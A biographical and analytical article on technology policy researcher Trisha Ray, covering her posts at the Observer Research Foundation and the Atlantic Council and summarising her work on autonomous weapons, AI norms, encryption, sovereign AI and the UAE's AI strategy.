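# Trisha Ray: career and work from the Observer Research Foundation to the Atlantic Council GeoTech Center

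## Education, posts and advisory roles

Trisha Ray is a technology policy researcher who studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), affect security and relations between states. Ray is an associate director and resident fellow at the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, according to the council's staff biography, *Trisha Ray*. Ray previously worked in New Delhi at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a large Indian think tank. The site of DFRLab, another Atlantic Council programme, lists Ray's articles on a page titled *Trisha Ray*, and the latest date from November 2026.

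### Education and early work

Ray has a BA (Honours) in journalism from Lady Shri Ram College, part of Delhi University, and an MA in security studies from Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington. The biographies that list both degrees are consistent, but none includes a year for either.

Before ORF, Ray worked at the Asia Society Policy Institute, the policy arm of a New York organisation concerned with relations between Asia and the United States. Ray helped convene a series of dialogues there between the United States and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), with representatives from Congress and Southeast Asian embassies. Ray also worked on AI and warfare, energy security and nuclear issues. Only one biography mentions this job, on Schmidt Futures' 2022 fellowship page, *International Strategy Forum*. The others start with ORF, probably because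 most are only a paragraph or two long.

### Observer Research Foundation

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) was founded in 1990 and conducts research on governance, foreign policy and economic development for India. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, describes ORF as independent and nonpartisan and awarded it $1.5 million in three grants between 2016 and 2022. ORF also receives money from companies and governments. In one period covered by its donor disclosures, apparently the one just before January 2023, the conglomerate Reliance Industries gave 25 million rupees in core funding and a general grant. India's Ministry of External Affairs gave 18.3 million rupees for projects, and Mastercard, Shell and the United Nations Development Programme gave smaller sums. The Hewlett Foundation's grant page, *Observer Research Foundation*, records American support for ORF's Cyber Initiative.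 The support paid for staff, outside research and workshops.

ORF is linked to the ministry through the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly geopolitics conference, as well as through grants. According to *Parent Entity*, an article in the Indian long-form magazine The Caravan, ORF did much of the organising and paid much of the cost, while the ministry gave the event official standing and some funding. In Delhi, Ray worked on Indian technology policy, in which both the ministry and Reliance, the owner of a very large mobile network, have an interest. This makes ORF's funding relevant to her work there, though it is not evidence about any particular paper.

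Ray belonged to the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology (CSST) at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF). ORF's page for the centre lists publications on cybersecurity, nuclear safety, space governance, and technology partnerships with countries such as Australia. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan directed CSST before joining a think tank in Canberra, according to her Australian Strategic Policy Institute speaker biography, *Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan*. The current director, Sameer Patil, previously worked for the secretariat of India's National Security Council, according to Aspen Digital's *Sameer Patil*.

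As a fellow at CSST, Ray researched, wrote, and ran projects and meetings on AI governance, data protection, the regulation of online platforms, cybersecurity and semiconductors. By 2022 Ray was leading ORF's work on emerging technologies and geopolitics. Ray also led the ASEAN-India Track 1.5 dialogue on cyber issues. Track 1.5 meetings include both officials and outside experts.

### Titles at ORF

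Biographies of Ray differ on the rank Ray held at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF). Those from Forum 2000, a Prague foundation that holds conferences on democracy, and Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, list "associate fellow". Those from ORF itself, the Atlantic Council and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, list "fellow". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's biography lists a higher title than either.

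| Biography | When written | Title at ORF | Role at CyFy, ORF's technology conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum 2000 | During the ORF years | Associate fellow | None given |
| Schmidt Futures | 2022 | Associate fellow | Co-chair |
| Carnegie Council | After the move to Washington | Associate fellow | None given |
| Atlantic Council | After the move | Fellow | Chair |
| Observer Research Foundation | After the move | Fellow | Chair |
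| ITIF | After the move | Fellow | Chair |
| Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada | After the move | Deputy director and fellow | None given |

Associate fellow and fellow are very probably successive ranks at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), whose staff list includes junior, associate, senior and distinguished fellows. Both biographies from Ray's time in Delhi give the lower rank, and "fellow" appears only in biographies from after Ray left. Carnegie Council's biography is an exception because it lists Ray's Washington post alongside the lower ORF rank. Its page also lists an April 2021 podcast in which Ray took part, so someone most likely added the new job to a biography from that year without updating the old title.

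The three biographies that use "fellow" probably all come from one original, since ITIF's text is the same as the Atlantic Council's and ORF's differs only slightly. ORF's copy is still some evidence for "fellow", because ORF would know what rank Ray had held there.

The title "deputy director" appears only in the Canadian biography. It is compatible with the other sources, since a person can help run a centre while holding a fellow's rank, and a short biography might list only one of the two titles. But ORF's page omits it, and without a dated ORF document that includes it, the title remains plausible but unconfirmed.

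### The chair of CyFy

CyFy is ORF's annual technology policy conference. ORF's president, Samir Saran, founded it, according to his Lowy Institute speaker biography (*Samir Saran*), which describes the conference's field as cybersecurity and internet governance. By the time Ray was involved, the programme was wider. The 2021 meeting, themed "The Big Pause", dealt with who would own the future of technology after the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Munk School (2021), the University of Toronto's school of global affairs. One of the school's distinguished fellows spoke there on inequality in technology trade and published a research paper as part of the conference. The 2022 meeting ran from 26 to 28 October in New Delhi (Secure World Foundation, *Victoria Samson will speak at CyFy*, 2022). The organisers said in ORF's announcement that they wanted policymakers, technologists and civil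 society to question dominant narratives about technology.

Ray held the chair as part of the job at ORF. The 2022 biography lists Ray as co-chair, and the later ones list Ray as chair. Either Ray first shared the role and then held it alone, or the later biographies simplified the title. None of the biographies gives the years Ray held the role.

### The move to Washington

The Atlantic Council promotes American engagement abroad, chiefly with allies, through papers, meetings and training. Its *2023–2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists the GeoTech Center alongside programmes on regions, energy, economics and China.

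The GeoTech Center opened in 2020 to study emerging technologies and develop policies for using them well. In its launch announcement, the Atlantic Council named the consultancy Accenture, the security-ink maker SICPA, the Rockefeller Foundation and Carnegie Mellon University as founding partners. Amazon Web Services was a corporate supporter. The first fellows included the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull and the British computer scientist Wendy Hall. The fellows were to identify government and company choices that affect how new technologies are used, recommend better ones, and help set priorities for investment and cooperation.

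In May 2024 the Council grouped the center with four other programmes as the Atlantic Council Technology Programs. One of the four, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), investigates the manipulation of information online and has articles by Ray on its site. The Atlantic Council (2024) described the GeoTech Center then as a bridge between technologists and policymakers, working on AI, data, space and climate. The center had also run a course, AI Connect, for 300 policymakers from more than 70 countries. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who previously worked on AI policy at the US National Science Foundation, now oversees all five programmes, according to the Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*.

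Ray had probably joined the Atlantic Council by August 2023, and almost certainly by October. The earliest item in DFRLab's *Trisha Ray*, an older portion of the byline list, is an August 2023 article on India's "right to repair" policy for electronics. Think tanks also publish outsiders, so one article does not prove employment. The next item, a collection of reactions to President Biden's executive order on AI from October 2023, is better evidence because its byline is "Atlantic Council experts". In November, Ray published an article with Hall on cooperation between rival powers over AI risks.

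The Atlantic Council seems not to have announced Ray's appointment. It does issue press releases about the people who run the center, but Ray's post was more junior. The Atlantic Council (2022) announced in June of that year, for example, that Lloyd Whitman, a former White House science official, would become the center's senior director.

Ray's start date at ORF in Delhi is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published an article by Ray (2021), *The Encryption Debate in India*, in March 2021, and the podcast on Carnegie Council's page followed in April, but neither date shows when Ray joined ORF. According to the Canadian biography, Ray led cross-border research on AI and technology policy for eight years. The biography was written after the move to the Atlantic Council, so the eight years began between 2015 and 2018, and they may include work before ORF. The end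 of Ray's time at ORF is clearer, because Ray was an associate fellow in spring 2022 and had an Atlantic Council byline by August 2023. That leaves about fifteen months for the promotion to fellow and any time as deputy director.

### UNESCO's Information Accessibility Working Group

Ray's one advisory role outside these jobs is on the Information Accessibility Working Group at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Ray was a member by 2022 and kept the role after leaving ORF. The group belongs to UNESCO's Information for All Programme, which helps member states with policy on access to information. ITU's *Harnessing digital public goods and fostering digital cooperation* (2025), a session page from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists accessibility as one of the programme's six priorities. How Ray joined is not public. Governments can propose members for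 the programme's working groups, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO IFAP focuses on digital inclusion* (2026) reported that UNESCO officials encouraged them to do so at a meeting in May 2026.

The group discusses policy and writes guidance. Ray co-wrote UNESCO's *Global Challenges for Information Accessibility* (2025), a brief that grew out of the group's discussions, with seven others. They included the lead author, Andrea Millwood Hargrave, a consultant on communications policy, and the group's chair, Cordel Green, who heads Jamaica's broadcasting regulator. "Accessibility" here covers whether information is available and affordable, whether people with disabilities can use it, languages, open-source software and the ability of computer systems to exchange data.

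The brief proposes eight principles for governments: universal design, meaningful connectivity, inclusivity, transparency, information integrity, legal conformity, efficiency and flexibility. It illustrates them with examples of national practice. Meaningful connectivity means having a fast, reliable connection, a suitable device and the skills to use it. On this principle, the brief cites a 2024 Brazilian study, which found that 84% of Brazilians used the internet in 2023 but only 22% were meaningfully connected. An example from India is the network of Common Service Centres, where local entrepreneurs help people in rural areas use government services online. The principles are not binding, and the brief carries a notice that its opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily UNESCO's. Individual passages are not attributed, so the extent of Ray's contribution is unknown.

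### Fellowships

Ray's other two outside affiliations are programmes for people early in their careers, and neither involves advising the host organisation. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, set up its Young Leaders programme in 2004 and aims it mainly at people aged 25 to 35 with some experience of Indo-Pacific security. According to Pacific Forum's *Young Leaders Program*, the network has more than 1,000 members from 56 countries. Members can apply to attend the 15 to 20 conferences and other events the institute holds each year, and those who go often have to write a paper afterwards.

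According to Pacific Forum's *Young Leaders FAQs*, there is no minimum attendance, most members go to at most one or two meetings a year, and new members may use the title as soon as they receive their acceptance letter. The title is therefore evidence that Ray was selected, but little evidence of how much Ray has done there. Pacific Forum assigns members to cohorts by year of admission, but Ray's biographies don't give the year.

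Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, ran the one-year International Strategy Forum fellowship to build a network of people working on technology and world politics. Schmidt Futures (2022) named Ray in the first Asian class, which had 25 fellows from ten countries. The class met in Singapore from 24 to 28 April 2022, with the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies as partner.

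Fellows kept their ordinary jobs. Ray's class included a commodity trader, a Reuters correspondent, a vice-minister from Kazakhstan and the head of strategy at HSBC in Singapore. By the following February, the forum had grown to four regional groups, with 117 new fellows and an 11-month term, according to Schmidt Futures' *117 rising leaders from North America, Africa, Asia, and Europe announced* (2023). Ray's year ended around April 2023, four months before the first Atlantic Council article.

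## Research papers at the Observer Research Foundation

Ray published her main papers from her Delhi years between December 2018 and April 2022. Most are about how India and other countries outside the small group of technology leaders should respond to technologies and rules that come largely from elsewhere.

### Autonomous weapons

In 2018, as a junior fellow in ORF's Cyber Initiative, Ray wrote *Beyond the ‘Lethal’ in Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper on weapons that can find, select and attack targets without a human decision. Ray argued that debate about these weapons concentrated too much on the United States and China, and asked what use they would be to middle powers such as India, South Korea, Indonesia and the Philippines. The paper draws on official documents, news reports and exchanges with four specialists.

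The paper starts from three guidelines in a 2018 report by a United Nations expert group: humans remain accountable for what the weapons do, states must protect the weapons against theft and hacking, and international humanitarian law applies to them. Ray gives most weight to human accountability, because humanitarian law can hold states, and to some extent individuals, responsible, but not machines. Ray argues mainly that keeping people accountable would usually help a military mission.

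Ray expected autonomous systems on land borders to make up for a shortage of soldiers or reduce the strain on them. South Korea expected to lose a quarter of its population by 2060, and an estimated 1.1 million mines make its northern border dangerous to patrol. India has plenty of recruits, but its Border Security Force had 529 suicides between 2012 and 2018, compared with 491 deaths in action. Ray expected surveillance equipment that sends information to human operators to come first.

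Armed systems could follow, with a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine finds a target and a person decides whether to fire. South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun could also fire without permission, but after criticism the country made human approval a permanent requirement. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it. Ray called this ethically fraught, but thought its speed could make it a first line of defence.

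Ray described an urban operation in which a swarm of drones maps the area and marks hospitals and schools for protection. A human commander adjusts the plan, and armed drones shield the troops as they enter. Ray's examples were Kashmir, where civilian deaths rose from 15 in 2016 to 40 in 2017, and Marawi in the Philippines, where a battle with Islamic State-linked fighters displaced 98% of the population. Ray thought machine learning was too unreliable for full autonomy in such places, but that requiring a person to approve every decision could be too slow. Ray therefore proposed that skilled operators supervise the system.

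Ray proposed an armed version of the harbour surveillance system that India's navy ran at Mumbai and Visakhapatnam. The existing system could detect intruders but not act against them. In the armed version, drones and underwater vehicles could issue warnings or fire warning shots, but an authorised person would decide whether to use lethal force, because software cannot weigh the diplomatic consequences.

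Much of this is a case for autonomy in general, because border sensors, supply drones, minesweepers and guns that need a person's permission to fire all fall outside Ray's own definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In the riskiest proposal, which does involve such a weapon, Ray suggested that an armed autonomous network could destroy Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons before Pakistan used them. Ray did not discuss the chance that Pakistan, fearing such a strike, would use them sooner.

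In August 2019, Ray wrote about China's military AI in *India Must Take the Lead in the AI Norms Race*. China was developing deep-sea AI systems partly to protect its nuclear forces from the United States, and Ray argued that this would unsettle the nuclear balance with India. Ray wanted Indian diplomats to press for a rule against fully autonomous nuclear systems.

The 2018 paper has three recommendations for India:

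- Train AI specialists who also understand military operations.
- Set up a "Futures Command" in each of the three armed services, modelled on the US Army's, to plan long-term purchases and work with private manufacturers.
- Give each command a committee on human accountability, with rules on lethal force and a requirement to analyse how each AI system could fail.

Ray limited the argument to democracies with some transparency, since governments that answer for civilian deaths have a reason to reduce them.

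The Carnegie Endowment (2016) had already published an argument that India should develop autonomous weapons and that a pre-emptive ban was premature. Ray's paper added the comparison with other middle powers and the detail on accountability. The UN group released a fuller set of eleven guiding principles in 2019, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

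Ray later called India's position "ambivalent by design" in an interview with Analytics India Magazine, *In Conversation With Trisha Ray, Associate Fellow At The Observer Researcher Foundation*. India wanted to keep its military options open, protect its technology industry and look responsible abroad. Ray also warned of an arms race, because Pakistan would probably stop supporting a ban if India deployed such weapons.

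India has stayed close to that position. It opposed a December 2023 resolution that sought states' views on autonomous weapons, according to *India’s integration of autonomous weapons raises complex legal, ethical and security issues*, a critical article in the Pakistani newspaper The Nation. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, describes India as favouring flexible, voluntary commitments.

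### AI norms

By 2019 governments, companies and international bodies had published many sets of AI principles, and most endorsed ethics, transparency, fairness and explainability. In *Formulating AI norms*, Ray (2019) asked why this agreement had not produced universal norms. Ray's explanation was partly that each party wanted to shape the rules in its own interest.

In the brief, Ray sorts the content of existing frameworks into three categories, each with its own means of enforcement, rather than proposing a new code.

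| Norm | What it requires | Who upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | AI follows the laws that apply to it | States, which can punish violations |
| Ethicality | AI benefits humanity and causes no undue harm | Organisations themselves, voluntarily |
| Robustness | Technical measures, such as explainability and failsafes, support the other two | Engineers, who build the measures into the system |

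In this scheme, a company that obeys a privacy law is acting lawfully but not ethically, even if the law has an ethical origin. Because AI was already in wide use, Ray compared AI norms to zoning rules that arrive when a house is half built, rejecting the common comparison to the house's foundations.

The brief then draws four lessons from recent cases. The first is that technology companies are poorly placed to lead. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on responsible AI, whose eight members came from only four countries. One member resigned, and 3,000 employees signed a petition against another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it.

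Ray argued that companies publish principles to win back trust, but people who distrust them won't take part. In a 2017 survey of American voters, Google's trust rating was 13% and Facebook's was 10%. Ray added that people make ethical decisions within the limits of their own situation, and so often fail to foresee the results. When Facebook introduced advertising based on user data in 2009, nobody could have predicted that it would be used to influence an election.

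The second lesson is that vague principles do harm when powerful actors ignore them. A government-backed Chinese academy promised AI that would serve all humanity, but its principles did not mention police or military uses. Meanwhile, the state used mass surveillance against the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority. Ray made the same criticism of democracies. India's national strategy endorsed responsible AI, yet airports were testing facial recognition under the DigiYatra scheme before the country had a strong data law or a clear way for passengers to opt out.

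Third, one technology can need different rules in different places. A passenger waits in a queue if facial recognition fails at Hyderabad airport, but London's police may arrest an innocent person if it fails when they use it. The comparison is useful but covers only errors. Ray separately listed the risk of a stolen database of faces, which would be serious in either city.

In the last lesson, Ray argued that designers should sometimes build in a bias that offsets existing inequality. Amazon trained a recruitment system on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the system learned to mark down résumés containing terms associated with women. In her view, removing explicit bias would not have been enough. A neutral system that rejected anyone with a one-year gap in employment would reject an accomplished woman who had taken a year off to care for a baby, even if it had no data on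 her sex. The example supports the point about indirect discrimination, but Ray does not settle in the brief who would choose the corrective bias or how large it should be.

The brief is stronger on why principles fail than on what should replace them, and it also leaves open who should lead. Ray used the term "norm entrepreneurs" for those who promote a new norm and must persuade enough influential actors to adopt it. For the norm to last, its content and the consequences of breaking it must be clear. Ray told norm entrepreneurs to start again, but did not name a body that could do better than the companies and great powers the brief criticises.

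Later ORF authors took up the same problem. In *Ethics of A.I*, Chahal (2022) asked whether writing high-level principles was worthwhile, and in *Moving Horizons*, Saran, Nandi and Patil (2024) argued for risk-based regulation. Ray reused the definition of legality almost word for word in the 2025 definition of sovereign AI.

### Cyber sovereignty and data sovereignty

In *The quest for cyber sovereignty is dark and full of terrors* (May 2020), Ray examined two terms that developing countries were using in negotiations over the internet. Ray defined "cyber sovereignty" as state control over technology-linked flows, with the state both defining and guaranteeing digital rights. "Digital colonialism" meant the dominance of a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, over other countries' markets.

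Ray argued that the terms "cyber sovereignty" and "digital colonialism" both mislead. Cyber sovereignty can mean taking back control from large companies, but it can also mean censorship, surveillance and internet shutdowns. Some analysts therefore treated any use of the term as support for China's model. Talk of digital colonialism sets rich northern countries against poor southern ones, though China is among the supposed colonisers and American and Chinese citizens can also be exploited.

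Ray wanted readers to look at each country's own reasons. In India, pressure for data protection came partly from civil society groups that wanted limits on government technology. In South Africa, it followed leaks of data on tens of millions of people. Ray added that South Africans trusted their regulators more, citing a table of 12 countries. However, the table ranks the quality of regulation, which is weak evidence of public trust.

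Ray's other 2020 work on the subject was a chapter on data governance in India for *Regulating the Cyberspace*, a collection from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025) cites the chapter in defining data sovereignty as a country's legal jurisdiction over all data generated within its borders. This is narrower than cyber sovereignty, which also covers information flows and rights. In 2025 Ray called the broader idea "digital sovereignty" and extended it to include the duties, as well as the rights, that the state defines.

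India's law now goes beyond the 2020 definition of data sovereignty. Ray noted in 2025 that the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 can apply to data processing outside India if it concerns people within the country's jurisdiction.

### India–Australia technology report

In October 2020 Ray published *Critical technologies and the Indo-Pacific*, a policy brief on technology cooperation between India and Australia, with Aakriti Bachhawat, Danielle Cave and Jocelinn Kang of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of ORF. The brief makes 14 recommendations on fields including 5G, AI, quantum technology and rare-earth minerals. Although the Australian High Commission in New Delhi gave the two institutes A$40,000 towards the work, the brief raises awkward subjects, such as rising illiberalism in India.

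The two governments have since gone further with a 2026 agreement, DFAT's *Australia–India Partnership on Cyber, Critical Technologies and Supply Chains*, which includes joint work on international standards for safe and secure AI.

### The encryption debate

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. WhatsApp uses it, so the company cannot give the police the text. In a March 2021 paper for Carnegie, Ray examined how India was trying to reconcile encryption with police access. India had no national encryption policy, because the government had dropped a 2015 version after critics called it a decryption policy.

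The main law was Section 69 of the Information Technology Act, which lets the authorities order companies to decrypt messages. Ray pointed out that such orders only really work if the company holds the key. Two newer measures affected the question:

- The Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 would have required companies to protect personal data with safeguards such as encryption. Section 35 would have let the central government exempt any of its agencies from the law.
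- The Intermediary Guidelines of 2021 required large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message if a court, or an authority acting under Section 69, ordered it.

The government's case for tracing began with mob lynchings that followed messages forwarded on WhatsApp. A parliamentary committee also wanted to trace people who distributed child sexual abuse material. The Software Freedom Law Center, a legal charity, objected that Section 69 had inadequate safeguards. B. N. Srikrishna, the judge who chaired the committee that drafted the first data bill, called the 2019 version dangerous.

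The state's interests were also divided. Financial regulators wanted stronger encryption after a series of data leaks. One leak exposed users of the payments app BHIM through a website of the Common Services Centres, a rural network. The UNESCO brief later cited the network as good practice.

Ray described two possible compromises. Officials suggested giving each message a hash, a short code computed from its content, so that a service could trace the first sender without reading the text. Ray was unsure whether this would work. One difficulty is that changing a single character produces a new hash. Two industry bodies proposed storing a decryption key on each device, which would let police read messages only if they lawfully held the phone. Ray thought this could limit remote surveillance while still helping prosecutors. She did not endorse a single solution, but she criticised the grounds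 for both decryption orders and government exemptions as too broad.

The paper's account of data protection is out of date because of the 2023 act. CESCUBE's *The Battle for Bytes* describes the act as India's legal framework for personal data, the role intended for the 2019 bill. The tracing rule outlasted the bill's chances of becoming law, and Ray still presented the rule as current law in April 2022. Ray had also hoped that a new national cybersecurity strategy would clarify the government's view of encryption. In August 2021 the responsible official was still promising the strategy for later that year, according to Synergia Foundation's *Tempering Cyber Sovereignty* (2021).

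### AI and climate change

In *Common but Different Futures* (2021), Ray asked whether AI would make climate policy more unequal. The report drew on published studies and an ORF meeting in February 2021 with researchers, companies and civil society groups. Its title refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in climate treaties that all countries must act but richer ones, which have emitted more, should do more.

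Ray argued that a few countries would gain most from AI while others shared the harm to the climate. On average, four large cloud companies had 39.5% of their data-centre zones in the United States. Ray also doubted the companies' promises to reach net-zero emissions, because they relied on carbon offsets and published little about their supply chains. More efficient models might not help either, since cheaper computing can lead people to use more of it.

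The energy figures are less reliable. Ray cited a 2015 forecast that data centres would use 539 terawatt-hours in 2018, and a 2020 study that put their actual share at about 1% of world electricity. The forecast was roughly double that amount, and Ray did not comment on the difference. The discrepancy weakens the same forecast's figure for 2030, but not the argument about unequal benefits.

Ray recommended better local data on emissions and compatible standards across regions, so that companies could not move data centres to countries with lax rules. She also recommended that developing countries work out how differentiated responsibilities would apply to AI before richer countries and companies set the terms.

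### ASEAN–India cyber dialogue

The last of these publications, *An ASEAN-India Cybersecurity Partnership for Peace, Progress, and Prosperity* (2022), is a conference report with Ray as its only named author. It summarises the third Track 1.5 dialogue between India and Southeast Asian countries, which ORF and India's Ministry of External Affairs held online on 20 October 2021 with 55 participants.

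Participants at this meeting also disagreed about encryption. Southeast Asian entrepreneurs valued it for protecting new customers, while Indian representatives called it a double-edged sword. Ray recommended a dialogue on a regional encryption standard, yearly joint exercises and a shared collection of malware samples, with a portal for reporting threats. India and ASEAN held their first official cyber policy dialogue in October 2024. They discussed training and threat assessment, according to the Indian news site ThePrint.

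## Atlantic Council reports on sovereign AI and national AI strategies

Much of Ray's work at the Atlantic Council is about what governments want from AI and how they plan to get it. The main publications are a 2025 brief that defines "sovereign AI" and two 2026 reports, on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India.

### How "sovereign AI" became popular

*Sovereign remedies*, Ray's April 2025 brief, starts from the different things governments meant by sovereign AI. Some wanted to preserve their culture or values, and others to protect citizens' data, expand their economies or strengthen national security. Some wanted foreign AI companies to have a physical presence in the country because no global rules could hold them to account.

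Ray argued that analysts had mapped the methods countries used to pursue sovereign AI but had neglected their goals, and had not worked out how it differs from older ideas such as data sovereignty. The goals matter because each requires a different amount of domestic capability. For example, a good privacy law might be enough to protect citizens' data, but building a domestic AI industry also requires chips, electricity and engineers.

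Ray traced the popularity of the term "sovereign AI" to Nvidia, the American company that designs AI chips. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a summit in Dubai that every country needs sovereign AI. He was finishing a tour of Asia that led to deals on national language models and supercomputers. By May, Nvidia was describing sovereign AI in its earnings report as a business worth billions of dollars, according to DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024), an essay to which Ray contributed.

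Other companies had used similar language earlier, which Ray attributed partly to European regulation. In 2020 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, named privacy, national security and local economic opportunity as the goals behind digital sovereignty, and said Microsoft should advance all three.

Governments had their own reasons for wanting sovereign AI. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which launched the Southeast Asian language model SEA-LION, complained that Western models had "a very particular West Coast American bias". The African Union warned that AI from outside the continent could undermine sovereignty and civil liberties. Huang's tour helps explain why Nvidia promoted the term, but it does not show how much of the demand Nvidia created.

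### The four components

Ray proposed that sovereign AI has four components:

- **Legality:** people design, develop and use AI in line with the laws that apply to it.
- **Economic competitiveness:** AI creates value for the host economy. Some governments also want a national AI industry.
- **National security:** AI in critical infrastructure, the military and similar functions has extra safeguards against disruption.
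- **Value alignment:** models fit the political and constitutional values of the country or region.

Ray drew on these to define sovereign AI as "a model of AI development and deployment" in which the inputs follow "a state or political union's laws and institutional frameworks". The outputs must be "contextually relevant" and "secure", and must "create value for the economy".

The legality component and the accounts of data and digital sovereignty come from Ray's Delhi papers, but the treatment of values is new. Ray's 2019 ethical norm concerned humanity as a whole, while the 2025 values are those of a state or a union of states, because Ray saw sovereignty as a principle for organising states, not individuals or communities.

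Value alignment in this sense differs from AI alignment, the research problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values their developers intend. A model could do exactly what its American developer wanted and still conflict with another country's constitution.

Ray expected governments to weigh the components differently. The United States puts most weight on keeping its lead in AI. Values also vary. The African Union's are a response to neocolonialism, while Taiwan emphasises democracy in opposition to mainland China.

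### What the definition rules out

Ray allows foreign partners as long as the partnership meets all four components. If a government paid an American company to build a model in the national language and run it on the company's servers, the company would have to follow local law when gathering training data, and the project would have to create value in the country. The model's answers would have to be fluent and consistent with the constitution. If hospitals or the army relied on the model, the government would need protection against the company or Washington cutting off the service.

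The definition therefore rules out a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, or a foreign service that the army uses with no fallback. It does not require the country to own the model, the chips or the data centre, so it is hard to tell sovereign AI from well-regulated imported AI. A foreign chatbot that complied with local law, suited local users and helped local businesses would seem to qualify, even if nobody in the country controlled it. Ray called another definition, from a coalition at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the most all-encompassing. It would exclude that chatbot because it requires the country to retain control.

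Ray had described one way to limit dependence a month earlier, in an Atlantic Council article about Elon Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, coming to India. India's telecoms regulator proposed a five-year licence instead of the twenty years Musk had reportedly wanted, and Indian telecoms companies kept their partnerships with European satellite operators. Ray called this a "hybrid" approach to technological sovereignty.

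Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) offered a more systematic method in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, a report from a joint forum of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies. They were not replying to Ray. They divided AI into layers, from minerals and energy through chips and data to models and applications. A few countries or companies dominate crucial points in this chain, so almost no country could control all of it.

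Their alternative is "managed interdependence". A government lists its dependencies layer by layer, decides which it can realistically reduce, spreads its purchases among several suppliers, and adopts technical standards that make switching easier. In the national language model example, the government would check whether it could move the model to another company's servers. Ray's definition has no such test, though the findings of Tanner and colleagues also support her decision not to require full control.

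The two accounts of what governments want are similar. Like Ray, Tanner and colleagues named security and economic value, and they combined law, language and social norms in a third motive. Ray's components do not include their fourth motive, more influence over international rules.

*The sovereignty trap* is more critical of sovereign AI, but it is not an outside critique of Ray's definition. DFRLab published it nine months before the brief, and its citation lists Ray among five authors. They described three dangers:

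- Countries that develop AI alone may undermine international cooperation on its risks, especially if they restrict the flow of data across borders.
- Governments may become the only guarantors of rights, which also lets them deny those rights. State-curated data may harm marginalised groups.
- A government may use its model as a weapon against opponents. A system trained on autocratic views could identify activists or a free press as threats.

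Ray's openness to foreign partners in 2025 partly addresses the first danger, but the other two remain. Ray warned readers not to confuse sovereign AI with individual rights, yet none of the four components protects those rights. A state that bans criticism of its leaders could build a censored model that meets the legality and value alignment requirements. The definition adequately describes what states are pursuing, but a government that adopted it as a goal would need a separate test for human rights. Ray has since argued that sovereign AI also needs safety research, which the four components also omit.

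### The United Arab Emirates report

In May 2026 the GeoTech Center began a series on "emerging AI powers", countries outside the leading group that are developing their own AI capabilities. The first report, *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), assesses the UAE. Ryan Pan is a junior member of the center's staff, and Raul Brens Jr. is its director.

They scored the country on five pillars. Each pillar's score is the average of two or three metrics, each marked from 1 (very limited) to 5 (leading). The evidence combines international rankings with policy documents, case studies and judgments about how well institutions work.

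| Pillar | Score | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision | 4.0 | Long-term vision 5; managing geopolitical competition 3 |
| Governance capacity | 3.0 | Institutional agility 3.5; ethics guidelines and their implementation 2.5; regulatory clarity 3 |
| Human capital | 3.3 | National training programmes 4; immigration pathways 4; AI talent pool 2 |
| Innovation ecosystem | 3.8 | Start-ups 4.5; venture funding 4; research and development 3 |
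| Industrial capacity | 3.2 | Public-private partnerships 4; data-centre capacity 3; energy and water 2.5 |

The UAE has national plans that run to 2071. Its AI strategy, issued in 2017, projected that AI would add $91.2 billion to the economy. The country's position between the United States and China is less secure. Under American pressure, G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. But Lunate, a company with the same chairman, took over G42's China fund, and American lawmakers still feared that US technology could reach the Chinese Communist Party. The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that Emirati security assurances were vital to Washington's decision to let the UAE buy advanced AI chips.

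The UAE appointed the world's first AI minister and has more than fifty chief AI officers, according to officials whom Ray and Pan interviewed. However, its 2024 AI charter is not binding, and Dubai's rules on AI in healthcare and on driverless vehicles do not apply in the free zones, which offer special terms to foreign investors. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, placed the country in "Tier 4" of its 2026 index, and Ray and colleagues pointed to the country's weak independent oversight. They concluded that quick decisions had left less room for public debate.

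Expatriates make up 89% of the UAE's population. New visas let skilled foreigners sponsor themselves or spend up to 120 days looking for work. Even so, LinkedIn ranked the UAE last of 20 countries for AI literacy skills. The PDF of the report gives the country's rank as 26th of 32 in a Stanford ranking of AI talent concentration, while the web version gives it as 22nd of 24.

The country has more than 5,600 start-ups, and the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor ranked it first of 54 economies for business environment. It was 14th in 2025 for papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Much of the money for start-ups comes from funds linked to the government, whose preferences influence which companies get support.

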